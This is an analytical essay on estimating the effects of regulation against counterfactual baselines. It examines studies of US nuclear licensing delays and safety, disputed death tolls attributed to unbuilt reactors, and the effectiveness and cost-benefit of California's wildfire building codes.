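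Benson instead had to deal one by one with confounders, outside factors that could affect both the length of a review and the number of later mishaps. Shoddy construction, for example, attracts scrutiny and also causes trouble once the plant is running. He had no data on construction quality, so he controlled for the experience of the firms that designed and built each plant. He also controlled for how liberal each state's policies were in each year, because liberal states intervened more in operating license reviews from the 1970s on and may also have watched plants more closely afterward. His other controls included the reactor's age, size and type of owner, and the number of reports from similar reactors.

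Benson still does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. To show that, he would have needed something that lengthened some reviews more or less at random, and he found nothing suitable. He considered interest rates, because utilities short of money postponed their plants, but such delays involve no extra scrutiny.

The same problem affects his main measure. According to Cohen, regulators timed operating license reviews to end when construction did, so a plant that was late for any reason also had a long review. When Benson controlled for construction cost and time, the estimate stayed at −0.4, which is reassuring. But the builders of a late plant also had more time to find faults, with or without a regulator's questions.

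The length of the construction permit review, the number of documents a state government filed, and the number of times a utility amended its safety reports had no visible relation to later mishaps. The extra months that permit reviews took after the Calvert Cliffs ruling therefore had no visible effect on safety in these data. Benson suggests that permit hearings dealt largely with questions common to all reactors, while operating license reviews set limits and procedures for a particular plant. He also thinks the result for amendments could hide a real benefit. If the staff demanded changes mainly to deficient designs and brought them up to the usual standard, heavily amended plants would end up about as safe as the rest.

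Benson illustrates the size of his main result with the change in review times. For applications filed after Calvert Cliffs, operating license reviews averaged 82 months, 3.9 times the earlier average of 21. Since 3.9 to the power of −0.4 is 0.58, the longer reviews would be associated with 42 percent fewer reports. This calculation extends the estimate well beyond the comparison behind it, because Benson controlled for reactor age and so compared plants of similar vintage, while the calculation covers a fourfold change between eras. His baseline is a similar reactor that was reviewed faster, rather than an industry without the rules of the 1970s.

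### Improvement after licensing

Benson could study change over time with reactor fixed effects, which compare each reactor with itself in different years. He found that the typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. The average was about five a month in the mid-1980s and has been about one every three months since 2001. A change in the reporting rules explains little of this decline, because the only extensive revision took effect in January 2001, after the steepest part of the fall.

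Licensing can't account for a decline that happened after the reactors were licensed. If the 42 percent difference is real and held throughout the period, a quickly reviewed reactor that filed five reports a month in the 1980s would have filed 2.1 fewer a month with a long review. At the recent rate of one report every three months, a long review would mean fewer than two fewer reports a year. Benson also grouped reactors by the year they started running and found no sign that newer ones were safer, although many of them had faced much tougher licensing.

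The data begin in 1984, though, so they miss any improvement that licensing had brought about before then. Regulation contributed to the later decline too, because the NRC kept inspecting plants and enforcing the requirements it had issued after Three Mile Island. The industry also did a lot voluntarily. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, as a private regulator funded by the utilities. Its first head was a retired admiral, chosen because the nuclear navy had an excellent safety record. Utilities also increased their full-scale control room simulators from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

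Some of this improvement belongs in a voluntary baseline, since owners have a financial reason to prevent certain mishaps. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied what happened when that reason became stronger. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies whose prices were not regulated. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, while an independent producer lost the revenue, which is considerable because a nuclear plant costs little to run once built. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

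Hausman used difference-in-differences to compare the sold reactors with those that stayed under regulated ownership. The two groups had similar safety records before the sales. In an earlier version of the study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), she estimated that the change of ownership reduced unplanned shutdowns and power changes by 17 percent, fires by 46 percent and serious enforcement actions by 35 percent. These estimates are imprecise, and the data are also consistent with small increases. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunity for mishaps. Per unit of electricity, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell 28 percent, and that result is statistically strong.

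Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of shutdowns and power changes after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a *Comment* (2019). The evidence that ownership changes made reactors safer is therefore fairly weak, but neither side found that safety got worse.

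The NRC's safety rules covered both groups of reactors throughout, so none of this shows how owners would behave without those rules. Hausman notes that owners have less to gain from precautions that don't affect output, such as guarding the site or looking after spent fuel. A voluntary baseline for nuclear safety should probably include fewer shutdowns but not much more spending on guards.

### From minor mishaps to core melts

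All of these studies measure events that are rarely serious. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* reports that French operators record about 12,000 events a year, of which officials class 600 to 800 as significant for safety. Most of those significant events do not come close to causing a core meltdown.

A core melt usually takes an initial fault followed by the failure of several safeguards. Its yearly probability is roughly the number of initial faults per year multiplied by the chance that all the safeguards then fail. If a reactor has one fault a year and its safeguards all fail together once in 5,000 faults, its risk of a melt is 1 in 5,000 a year. Cutting the number of faults by 42 percent would cut that risk by 42 percent, provided the safeguards stayed equally reliable. But moving the backup generators above flood level can greatly reduce the chance of a melt without preventing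 any routine shutdowns. The emergency cooling rules were also meant to make the safeguards less likely to fail, and counts of minor events mostly don't measure that.

Counting reports also gives a near-disaster the same weight as a nuisance. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. That discovery could add no more to a plant's total than a handful of harmless shutdowns. Benson suggests studying "significant precursors", events that could have led to a meltdown if a few more things had gone wrong. These would be a better measure, but there are far fewer of them than there are reports.

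### One core melt in 5,000 reactor-years

Accidents would be the best measure of reactor safety if there were enough of them. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. If core melts happen independently at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is e^(−rN). Setting that chance to 5 percent gives *r* ≈ 3/*N*, the usual 95 percent upper bound when no melts have occurred. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt, so the upper bound is about 0.00067 a year, or 1 in 1,500.

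In *U.S. nuclear industry*, the federal Energy Information Administration lists 94 reactors in operation in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years. Together they have run for about 4,100 reactor-years, and reactors that have since closed bring the full record to around 5,000. With one core melt in that record, the 95 percent range for the yearly rate per reactor is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900.

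Even the count of one is debatable, because it leaves out Fermi 1, a small experimental reactor in Michigan where some of the fuel melted in 1966. Including that accident would raise the bottom of the range almost tenfold.

Suppose slower licensing halved the risk of a meltdown, so that the same 5,000 reactor-years would have produced two meltdowns on average without it instead of one. The chance of exactly one meltdown is 37 percent if the average is one and 27 percent if it is two, so the actual record barely helps distinguish the two cases. Detecting a halving reliably would take more than 100,000 reactor-years under each kind of licensing, and today's American fleet would need over a thousand years to accumulate that many. Including foreign reactors would add Chernobyl and Fukushima to the data, but it would also add differences in design and regulation.

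Comparing accident rates before and after 1979 gives little evidence that slower licensing made reactors safer. American reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, so the rate appears to fall from one accident in 500 reactor-years to zero. But a single accident that was equally likely at any point in 5,000 reactor-years had a 1 in 10 chance of falling in the first 500. The drop is even less informative because the accident itself determined where the two periods were divided.

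Benson's result makes it plausible that slower operating license reviews had some safety benefit, and the accident record neither confirms nor contradicts this. The value of that benefit is very uncertain. Suppose again that the reviews halved the risk, that a reactor runs for 60 years, and that a meltdown costs $200 billion, close to the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Across the range of meltdown rates that fit the American record, the reviews would have prevented between $60 million and $13 billion of expected damage per reactor. Pielke puts the cost of delay at $700 million a year, which is on the high side. At that cost, the low figure would justify about a month of extra review and the high figure about 19 years.

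## Deaths attributed to reactors that were never built

Slow licensing may also have caused deaths. A utility that gives up on a reactor usually burns coal or gas instead, and pollution from those fuels kills people every year, even without accidents. Several researchers estimate that these deaths number in the millions, far more than any reactor accident has caused.

Their argument is that a shortage of reactors led power companies to burn more fossil fuel, which made the air dirtier, which shortened lives. Each link needs its own baseline. The analyst has to estimate how many reactors there would have been, which power plants they would have replaced, and how much longer people would have lived in the cleaner air. In its simplest form the calculation is:

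deaths = missing reactor-years × fossil electricity replaced per reactor-year × deaths per unit of fossil electricity

The three terms are multiplied together, so their errors compound. An analyst who overestimates each term by 50% ends up with a total about 3.4 times the correct value.

The three main estimates differ most visibly in the date they use for when the growth of nuclear power went wrong. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) puts it at around 1970. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) starts from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, starts from the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

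| Study | Break | Baseline | What is missing | Claimed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang | About 1970 | Early growth continues | 69,000 to 186,000 TWh of electricity worldwide | Up to 9.5 million deaths |
| Poberejsky and Gex | 1979 | US keeps pace with other countries | 188 US reactors by 2020 | 1.2 to 2.3 million US deaths |
| Makarin and colleagues | 1986 | Growth before Chernobyl continues | 389 reactors worldwide, 173 of them in the US | 318 million life-years, 141 million of them in the US |

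A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a large reactor produces about eight TWh a year. Adding the losses together would count many reactors twice, because the American reactors missing since 1986 are largely the same ones missing after 1979.

### How many reactors are missing

Makarin and colleagues compared how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. In their simplest version, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year afterward. Multiplying by 34 countries and 38 years gives an estimate of 389 reactors never built. Their other two versions, which control for national income or for each country's own trend, would more than double that count, so they used the lowest estimate. But all three assume that growth could have continued for decades. France, for example, already got about three quarters of its electricity from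 reactors by 1990, so it had little other generation left to replace.

Poberejsky and Gex used other countries to build a synthetic control for the United States without the accident. The synthetic United States had 284 reactors in 2020, while the real one had 96. The two matched only loosely before the accident. In 1970 the synthetic United States had 49 reactors and the real one had 78.

The choice of countries matters more. Poberejsky and Gex argue for using countries such as France and Japan, which kept building, and against using Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which tightened their rules and cut back construction as the United States did. They are right if Belgium, Spain and Sweden were reacting to Three Mile Island. But if those three cut back because they needed less new electricity, they are the best available guide to what the United States would have done, and leaving them out assumes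 in advance that nuclear power would have kept growing.

The next step is to estimate how large the unbuilt reactors would have been. Poberejsky and Gex noticed that patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" collapsed around 1980, just as reactors stopped getting larger. In 65 years of data, each additional patent of this kind was associated with about 7 more megawatts of capacity in the average reactor begun that year. They used other kinds of nuclear patent as a comparison group to estimate how many such patents there would have been without the accident, and concluded that new reactors would have reached about 4,000 megawatts by 2020, compared with about 1,250 for those actually under construction.

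This step is very weak. Any two things that rose until the late 1970s and then stalled will be correlated, and Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that the causal effect of patents on capacity is extremely hard to estimate. The patent category mostly covers devices such as nuclear batteries, which run on decaying isotopes. Reactors and nuclear power plants have their own categories, and patents in those showed no clear relation to reactor size. Countries that never stopped building haven't come close to 4,000 megawatts either, and the largest reactors in the world produce about 1,700.

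Lang instead extended the early fall in costs. A learning rate is the share by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. Lang put the American rate at 23 percent until the world had started building about 32 gigawatts of reactors, after which costs nearly doubled with each doubling of capacity. By 2015 capacity had doubled about four more times. If costs had kept falling 23 percent with each doubling, they would have dropped to about 35 percent (0.77^4) of their level at the turning point, or $349 per kilowatt, roughly a quarter of the cost of China's cheapest design.

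Lang assumed that if costs had kept falling, construction would have kept its pace. One scenario holds growth at 30 gigawatts a year, the average for 1984 to 1986, when more reactors were opening than ever before. The other fits a curve to construction starts from 1960 to 1976 and extends it to 2015. Both scenarios are based on the same history, but the second gives 2.7 times as much extra electricity as the first.

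### What the reactors would have replaced

Poberejsky and Gex, like Lang, hold electricity use at its actual level, so any additional nuclear power must replace another source. They assume that it replaces the fuel with the highest carbon emissions first. In their scenarios, oil disappears from the American grid at once. With more reactors of ordinary size, coal is gone by 2020. With the larger reactors, coal is gone by 2002 and gas by 2010, and nuclear power supplies about 94 percent of today's electricity instead of 18 percent.

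At the time, however, the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) judged that finishing the canceled reactors would mainly save oil and natural gas. Which fuel the reactors would have saved greatly affects the estimated death toll, because Lang attributes 60 deaths to each terawatt-hour of coal power and only 4 to each terawatt-hour of gas.

The assumption of fixed demand, which Lang calls conservative, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario, in which reactors cost about a tenth of what they do now. People would have used more electricity if it were that cheap, and reactors supplying the extra demand, from new air conditioners for example, would not have replaced coal plants.

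Makarin and colleagues used satellite readings of haze over the city nearest each nuclear plant instead of guessing which fuels nuclear plants replaced. They found that haze fell by roughly a fifth after a plant opened. They excluded China from their preferred analysis because the effect there was unusually large. But the readings begin in 2001, and no American plant opened at a new site between then and 2020, so the American estimate rests on data from other countries.

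The worldwide estimate of 318 million life-years lost also mixes units. It multiplies the effect of opening a plant, which may have several reactors, by the number of missing reactors. American plants have about 1.7 reactors each. If the missing reactors had been grouped the same way, the estimated loss would fall to about 185 million life-years.

### From dirty air to deaths

Makarin and colleagues used the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index to convert haze into years of life, and got about 816,000 life-years for each plant. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), considers the index's estimates somewhat high, but thinks Makarin and colleagues are almost certainly right that Chernobyl killed more people through lost reactors than through radiation. The index also assumes that people breathe the cleaner air all their lives, so a reactor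 missing only since 2020 counts as much as one missing since 1987.

Another estimate suggests that the American figure of 141 million life-years is too high. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* cites a 2019 study that put the loss from all fossil fuel pollution in the United States, including cars and factories, at 5.7 million life-years a year. Spread over 38 years, 141 million comes to 3.7 million a year, almost two thirds of the study's total. If the number of unbuilt reactors had grown steadily, the loss in the last few years would be about twice the average, which is more than the total for all fossil fuels. American air was dirtier in the 1980s, which explains some of the excess but probably not most of it.

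Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimates "should not be interpreted literally" and offer them only to show that the health effects were probably large. Klement's *Chernobyl killed 4 million people* takes them literally anyway. It divides 318 million lost life-years by a lifespan of 80 years, which treats every victim as a newborn. Air pollution mostly kills older people, so the same loss of life-years would mean many more deaths.

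Poberejsky and Gex used carbon dioxide as a proxy for the pollutants that cause the harm. From a federal estimate for a proposed climate rule, they derived a rate of 40 deaths per million tons. At that rate, building more reactors would have avoided 30.7 billion tons and 1.23 million deaths, or 2.26 million deaths if the reactors had also been larger. They also quote a European estimate for coal that works out to about 24.5 deaths per million tons, which would cut both death totals by almost 40 percent.

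### Closing reactors that already ran

These baselines are much less speculative when the reactors exist. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany shut about half of its reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used records of German power plants to estimate what each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. According to Makarin and colleagues, the three researchers found that the shutdowns cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with more air pollution as fossil fuel plants replaced the lost nuclear power.

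The German reactors closed after the Fukushima accident already existed, so nobody had to guess what they would have cost or whether anyone would have ordered them. Their output and the other plants on the grid were also known. The main uncertainty is how long the reactors would have kept running. Germany already had a plan to phase out nuclear power, which the government had relaxed shortly before the accident. If the relaxation would not have lasted, the closures only made the reactors shut down earlier.

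Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors within about a year. Poberejsky and Gex cite an estimate of about 23,000 deaths from the added pollution between 2011 and 2017, along with 2.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide. That is about 10 deaths per million tons of carbon dioxide, a quarter of the rate they apply to the United States. They also cite about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, which occurred because electricity became more expensive and people heated their homes less. A baseline that assumes fixed electricity demand leaves out these deaths.

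The same approach works for reactors still in service. Lang cites an estimate by Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen that the world's reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Their baseline removes reactors that were built, so it does not depend on why others were not.

### Three dates for one decline

The dates in the table come from different kinds of records. American reactor construction costs turned upward around 1970. Construction permits peaked at 23 in 1974 and stopped after 1979. The number of reactors in operation kept rising through the 1980s because utilities were still finishing projects they had already started.

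This delay weakens the case for using the Chernobyl date for the United States. According to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998), no utility had ordered a reactor since 1978, and utilities had canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, ordered in 1970, got its operating license in 1996. American utilities had already gone eight years without a new order when the Chernobyl accident happened. The accident may have prevented a revival, but the fleet would have stopped growing anyway once utilities finished the reactors still on order. Tabarrok makes the same mistake in reverse by concluding from the count of operating reactors that Three Mile Island had very little effect on construction.

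Chernobyl is a better explanation in some other countries. Italy, for example, closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987.

The baseline's start date largely determines the size of the estimated loss and what gets blamed for it. An analyst who starts around 1970 can project the steepest growth over the longest period, but the resulting loss combines the effects of licensing, the oil crisis, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Starting in 1986 includes the licensing rules of the 1970s and the response to Three Mile Island in the baseline, so the result can't measure their effects.

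### Slower demand and expensive loans

Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, argue that American nuclear power was in serious trouble before 1979, mainly citing the 40 percent of cancellations that came earlier. In a longer account, Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, the two describe what else had changed. Electricity use grew about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, a rate that doubles it in a decade, but only about 3 percent a year after the oil shocks, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. From 1975 to 1984, utilities had 30 to 41 percent more capacity than their customers needed at peak times, compared with the 15 to 20 percent they like to have. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980.

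Utilities had planned for much more electricity demand than there turned out to be. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that in 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have covered average consumption in 2016. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes an official report that called the 1974 drop in demand "entirely unexpected" and attributed it to appeals for conservation and customers' reaction to higher bills.

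The best evidence on why utilities canceled reactors comes from the Energy Information Administration, which reviewed the 100 canceled from 1972 to 1982. Lower demand forecasts caused or contributed to about half of the cancellations, and lack of finance to 44. Utilities said that changing rules and licensing delays contributed substantially to 37, but were never the only reason. The reasons overlap, and utilities may have preferred some explanations to others. The Tennessee Valley Authority could borrow easily, but by 1983 its demand forecasts had fallen so far that it could not justify finishing at least four reactors.

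Weak demand and high interest rates also hurt plants that burned fossil fuels, which makes those plants a rough comparison group. Utilities canceled only 39 of them over the same years, which together had about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors. Regulation could explain the difference, but reactors also cost more and took longer to build, so weak demand and high interest rates would have hurt them more under any rules.

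Poberejsky and Gex have a good reply to Hultman and Koomey. Before Three Mile Island, utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction. Between 1980 and 1984 they abandoned 32. Abandoning a half-built reactor is a much bigger decision than withdrawing an order, and most of the earlier cancellations were withdrawn orders.

Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident affected reactors already under construction, but they doubt that anyone would have ordered more without it. That seems right, given so much spare capacity. American utilities were building 94 reactors when the accident happened, and they eventually canceled 42 of them. This suggests a more modest baseline in which utilities finished all 94 and ordered no more, which gives 42 extra reactors instead of 188.

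### The share due to licensing

Even those 42 can't all count against the licensing system. An accident also frightens the public and lenders directly, and it gives competitors a chance to campaign against nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues found that in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident, fossil fuel companies' campaign donations rose about 40 percent relative to those of other firms. After the accident, members of Congress who received more of this money were less likely than others to cast pro-nuclear votes, especially on closely contested bills. They had been no less likely to do so before it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear power after the accident but showed no new interest in hospitals or clean water.

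This is fairly good evidence that the coal and oil industries exploited the accident, though it doesn't show how many reactors their efforts stopped. Some of their pressure probably worked through regulatory laws that made reactors more expensive. A baseline without the accident also leaves out the fear and the lobbying, all of which would remain if only strict licensing were removed, so it shows a larger loss than licensing alone could have caused.

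In the cancellation records, utilities mentioned licensing for 37 percent of the canceled reactors, which suggests a rough upper limit on the share of cancellations it caused. The actual share could be close to zero if the other reasons would have been enough.

### How many Chernobyls would offset the loss

Fewer reactors also mean fewer chances of a meltdown. Makarin and colleagues could not estimate how many accidents the slowdown prevented, and they say this benefit could be very important. One alternative is to calculate how many prevented accidents would offset the claimed loss.

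Scientific American puts the number of cancer cases from Chernobyl in the tens of thousands across Europe over 80 years. WePlanet DACH's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, describes such projections as extremely uncertain at low doses. If there are 40,000 cases, half are fatal, and each death shortens a life by 20 years, one such accident would cause 20,000 deaths and the loss of 400,000 life-years. It would take about 800 such accidents to offset 318 million life-years, and about 475 to offset Lang's highest estimate.

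The table below shows how far the estimate by Poberejsky and Gex falls as the assumptions change. The third row assumes the 42 unfinished reactors would have run from 1985 to 2020, and scales the deaths in the second row by years of operation. Each later row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | US deaths avoided | Chernobyls needed to offset them |
|---|---|---|
| 188 more reactors, and much larger ones | 2.26 million | 113 |
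| 188 more reactors of ordinary size | 1.23 million | 62 |
| Only the 42 reactors canceled after 1979 | About 370,000 | 19 |
| European death rate for coal | About 225,000 | 11 |
| Only the 37 percent where licensing may have been decisive | About 83,000 | 4 |

Faster licensing might also have made every American reactor more dangerous, including those that utilities did finish. If it had doubled the risk, the American record would include about one more meltdown at the rate of one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, and about seven more at one in 900, the highest rate consistent with that record. Seven meltdowns would exceed the break-even number in the last row only if most of them were as deadly as Chernobyl. The Chernobyl reactor lacked the containment building that American reactors have, and Three Mile Island released too little radiation to cause any detectable deaths.

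On deaths alone, finishing more reactors looks better under almost any plausible assumption, even though the headline figures of millions of deaths are not credible estimates of the harm from licensing. The comparison is closer when deaths are converted to money. At $10 million per death, the last row is worth $830 billion, and seven meltdowns at $200 billion each would cost more than that. A full account would also subtract the cost of building the reactors, which none of the three death tolls includes.

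## Fire and hurricane building codes compared with voluntary precautions

In October 1991, a wildfire in the hills above Oakland, California, killed 25 people and did $1.5 billion of damage. California responded with some of the strictest wildfire building codes in the world. Many wildfires have occurred since, often burning through streets with homes built both before and after the codes took effect. This gives economists a far better baseline than they have for reactors.

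### What the codes require

The early rules mostly concerned roofs. From 1995, new roofs in regulated areas had to meet a Class B fire rating, and from 1997 those in high-hazard areas had to meet Class A. In the Class A test, a material must withstand a foot-square brand of burning wood in high wind for 90 minutes without igniting. In 1999 the state banned unrated roofing everywhere.

In 2008 a new part of the building code, Chapter 7A, extended the rules to the rest of the house. New homes in regulated areas need fire-resistant siding and eaves, fine mesh over the vents to keep out embers, windows that resist fire for 20 minutes, and decks that don't burn.

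The rules apply automatically wherever the state provides firefighting, which includes many rural areas, but cities with their own fire departments could reject the state's maps of very hazardous zones. Of 208 local governments, 151 either accepted the maps or said their own rules were just as strong. Some cities refused the hazard label because they feared it would hurt property values, but adopted the rules anyway. A state fire official said the state didn't care what cities called the zones.

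The right baseline for a fire code is what owners and builders would have done without it. Some people would have chosen tile roofs anyway, because they like them or because they or their insurers worry about fire. A frozen baseline would credit the code with every fire-resistant roof in a regulated area, including these.

Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, estimated this voluntary baseline from homes built before 1990 that state inspectors examined after the 2019 and 2020 fires. Among homes whose features the inspectors could classify, 29 percent had fire-resistant eaves, 31 percent fire-resistant siding, 47 percent adequate vent screens and 54 percent adequate windows. They chose one third as the share of homes that would have met the code voluntarily.

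That is a rough guess, because for each feature the inspectors left more than half of the homes unclassified. They counted any double-paned window as adequate, though many people install those to save energy. The homes had also gone through at least 30 years of renovation, some of it under the codes.

### Homes on the same street

*Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), the version of the study later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reaches the same main conclusions as the 2021 version, which supplies the figures below. For the 2021 version, Baylis and Boomhower matched damage records from fire agencies and county assessors to tax records for the single-family homes inside each fire's perimeter. The data cover 55,408 homes in 112 wildfires between 2003 and 2020, in California and four other western states. The fires destroyed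 39 percent of these homes. Including the surviving homes makes the data useful because a list of burned homes can't show whether new ones burn less often.

Baylis and Boomhower compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of destruction = effect of building year + effect of that street in that fire + slope and vegetation

The street term controls for everything that homes on the same street had in common, such as the wind and how soon firefighters arrived. A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40 percent. The timing of this decline fits the rules. In state-regulated areas, the risk was flat for homes built up to about 1993 and then fell steeply for those built in the late 1990s. In the cities, it fell gradually over about 12 years,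 as expected if they adopted the rules at different times.

New homes might survive better for reasons other than the codes, such as fresher materials or less overgrown gardens. The economists therefore ran the same comparison where no wildfire code applied, in parts of California and in Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the chance of destruction differs from that of a pre-1998 home in an area without codes.

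| Year built | State-regulated areas | Cities in mapped hazard zones | Areas without codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | −2.2 | −3.1 | 0 |
| 1998–2007 | −11.2 | −12.1 | −3.8 |
| 2008–2016 | −15.9 | −15.9 | −0.6 |

Difference-in-differences gives a reduction of 13.1 points (15.9 − 2.2 − 0.6) for the newest homes in state-regulated areas and 12.2 points for the cities. The city figure probably understates the effect where the rules applied, because it covers every mapped zone, including those whose governments rejected the rules.

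The comparison group contains only 281 homes built from 2008 on, so the estimate of −0.6 points has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. The codes clearly worked, but the 13-point estimate of their effect could be several points too high or too low.

### When the rule reaches the comparison group

The same subtraction for homes built between 1998 and 2007, after the roof rules but before Chapter 7A, gives only 5.2 points. Homes in areas without codes also improved in those years, by 3.8 points, and the estimated effect of the roof rules depends on why those homes improved.

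If builders in the comparison group would have switched to better roofs anyway, the group's 3.8-point improvement belongs in the voluntary baseline and the rules' effect is 5.2 points. If they switched because California's rules had led suppliers to stock fire-rated roofing as standard, the rules caused that improvement too, so it shouldn't be subtracted and the effect is 9 points. The 1999 ban on unrated roofing certainly reached the Californian part of the comparison group. The 3.8 points could also be chance. The data can't settle this, so the best estimate of the roof rules' effect is between 5 and 9 points.

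Older homes in regulated areas also got safer. Anyone who replaced more than half of a roof in one year was supposed to use the new materials, although officials did little to enforce this. Homes from before about 1980 seem to have burned somewhat less often than those built just before the roof rules, probably because more of them had been reroofed since. Reroofing narrows the gap between old and new homes, so comparing the two understates the code's effect.

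Fire also spreads from house to house. Baylis and Boomhower found that one pre-code home within 10 meters raised a home's chance of destruction by 2 percentage points, and two or more raised it by 3.1. A nearby home built under the code added no measurable risk. The effect disappeared at 30 to 40 meters, which is about as far as fire experts expect one burning house to threaten another. That makes it unlikely that some other feature of the neighborhood explains the effect.

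A home built to code also protects the older home next door. The same-street method compares these two homes, so it could understate the code's benefit, but the effect is small. In regulated parts of California, the same-street comparison gives a benefit of 12.9 points for the newest homes, and comparing homes across the whole fire gives 14.5. Controlling for neighbors barely changes the same-street figure.

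Lessons from the disaster bias the estimate in the other direction, overstating the codes' effect. The Oakland fire would have happened with or without the later codes, so it belongs in the baseline. People who built homes in 1996 had seen the fire on television, and some of them would have chosen better roofs without a code. Comparing them with buyers in Oregon may not fully account for this, because Oregon buyers may have paid less attention to the fire. Homes in parts of California not covered by the codes provide a check, since their owners had seen the same pictures, but the data include only 249 such homes built after 1997.

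Evidence from other fires suggests that owners learn less from them than one might expect. According to Headwaters Economics' *Building wildfire-resistant homes after disasters will save billions*, survivors often worry that stricter codes will make rebuilding slower and more expensive, and may assume that a burned neighborhood is unlikely to burn again. *Does wildfire open a policy window?*, a study of eight American places, found that communities adapted most where destructive fire was new and the local government already had the capacity to regulate. Much of that adaptation came through government, so it is weak evidence of what owners would do alone.

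The baseline in the other states also includes official encouragement. NBER's *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022) notes that those states rely on information campaigns and incentives, and that California's mandate did substantially better. Encouragement may still have some effect. Richmond's *Building better* (2021) found more fire-resistant construction in communities that had joined Firewise, a voluntary program. But it used an insurance rating that puts only about 1 percent of Californian homes built since 2008 in the resistant classes, a smaller share than for homes built before 1995. The rating evidently measures something other than what the code requires.

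House prices also hint at voluntary demand for fire protection. *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026) reports that buyers pay a premium for Californian homes built to the code, roughly equal to the cost of a basic set of fire protections. A premium that large would give builders a reason to install the protections without a rule, but it might not exist without the code. Buyers can't easily tell a Class A roof from a Class C one, and the code lets them infer the roof's quality from the year of construction.

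### Which homes pass the cost test

Baylis and Boomhower then asked how likely a fire has to be before the code is worth its cost. The net benefit of protecting one home is:

yearly chance of a damaging fire × reduction in destruction, for the home and its neighbors × loss per destroyed home − cost of protection

The 13.1-point reduction is an average over all new homes, including those that would have met the code anyway. If a third of new homes would have, the whole gain came from the other two thirds, so protecting one of those homes cuts its risk by about 19.5 points (13.1 ÷ 0.67). It also cuts the risk to each neighboring home within 10 meters by 3.4 points. A destroyed home costs about $978,000, counting rebuilding, belongings, temporary housing and cleanup.

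Suppose a home with no close neighbors has a 0.45 percent chance of a damaging fire each year. Building it to code saves about $860 a year on average. Over 40 years, with future savings discounted at 5 percent a year, that is worth about $15,500. The economists assume that compliance adds $15,660 to the cost of a new home, so the code breaks even at a yearly risk of about 0.45 percent for this home, and at 0.27 percent for one with four close neighbors.

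The break-even risk falls as the assumed voluntary share rises. It would rise to about 0.68 percent if no builders would have met the code unasked, and fall to 0.34 percent if half would have. The measured gain is the same in each case, but the rule accounts for less of the cost when more people would have paid for protection anyway.

The cost figure depends on a second judgment about the baseline. In the underlying estimate, a compliant home costs no more than an ordinary one, because fire-resistant siding is cheaper than standard siding and the saving covers the better roof. Baylis and Boomhower left out that saving because they assumed builders would choose the cheaper siding without a rule. Yet only 31 percent of the older homes in the inspections had fire-resistant siding. The assumption makes the code look less worthwhile, and without it the code would pass a cost-benefit test at any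 level of fire risk. With a higher cost estimate of $29,429 per home, the break-even risk for a home with an average number of neighbors would be 0.71 percent, compared with 0.38 percent under the main estimate.

Retrofits are much harder to justify than protection built into a new home. Replacing the roof and outside walls of an existing home costs about $62,760, four times what the same protection adds to the cost of a new one. The owner has to replace a working roof, while a builder pays only the difference between one roof and another. The break-even risk is therefore also about four times as high, at 1.5 percent a year. Few places are that dangerous, although several zip codes exceed 2 percent. Cheaper partial measures, such as vent screens, might still be worth their cost.

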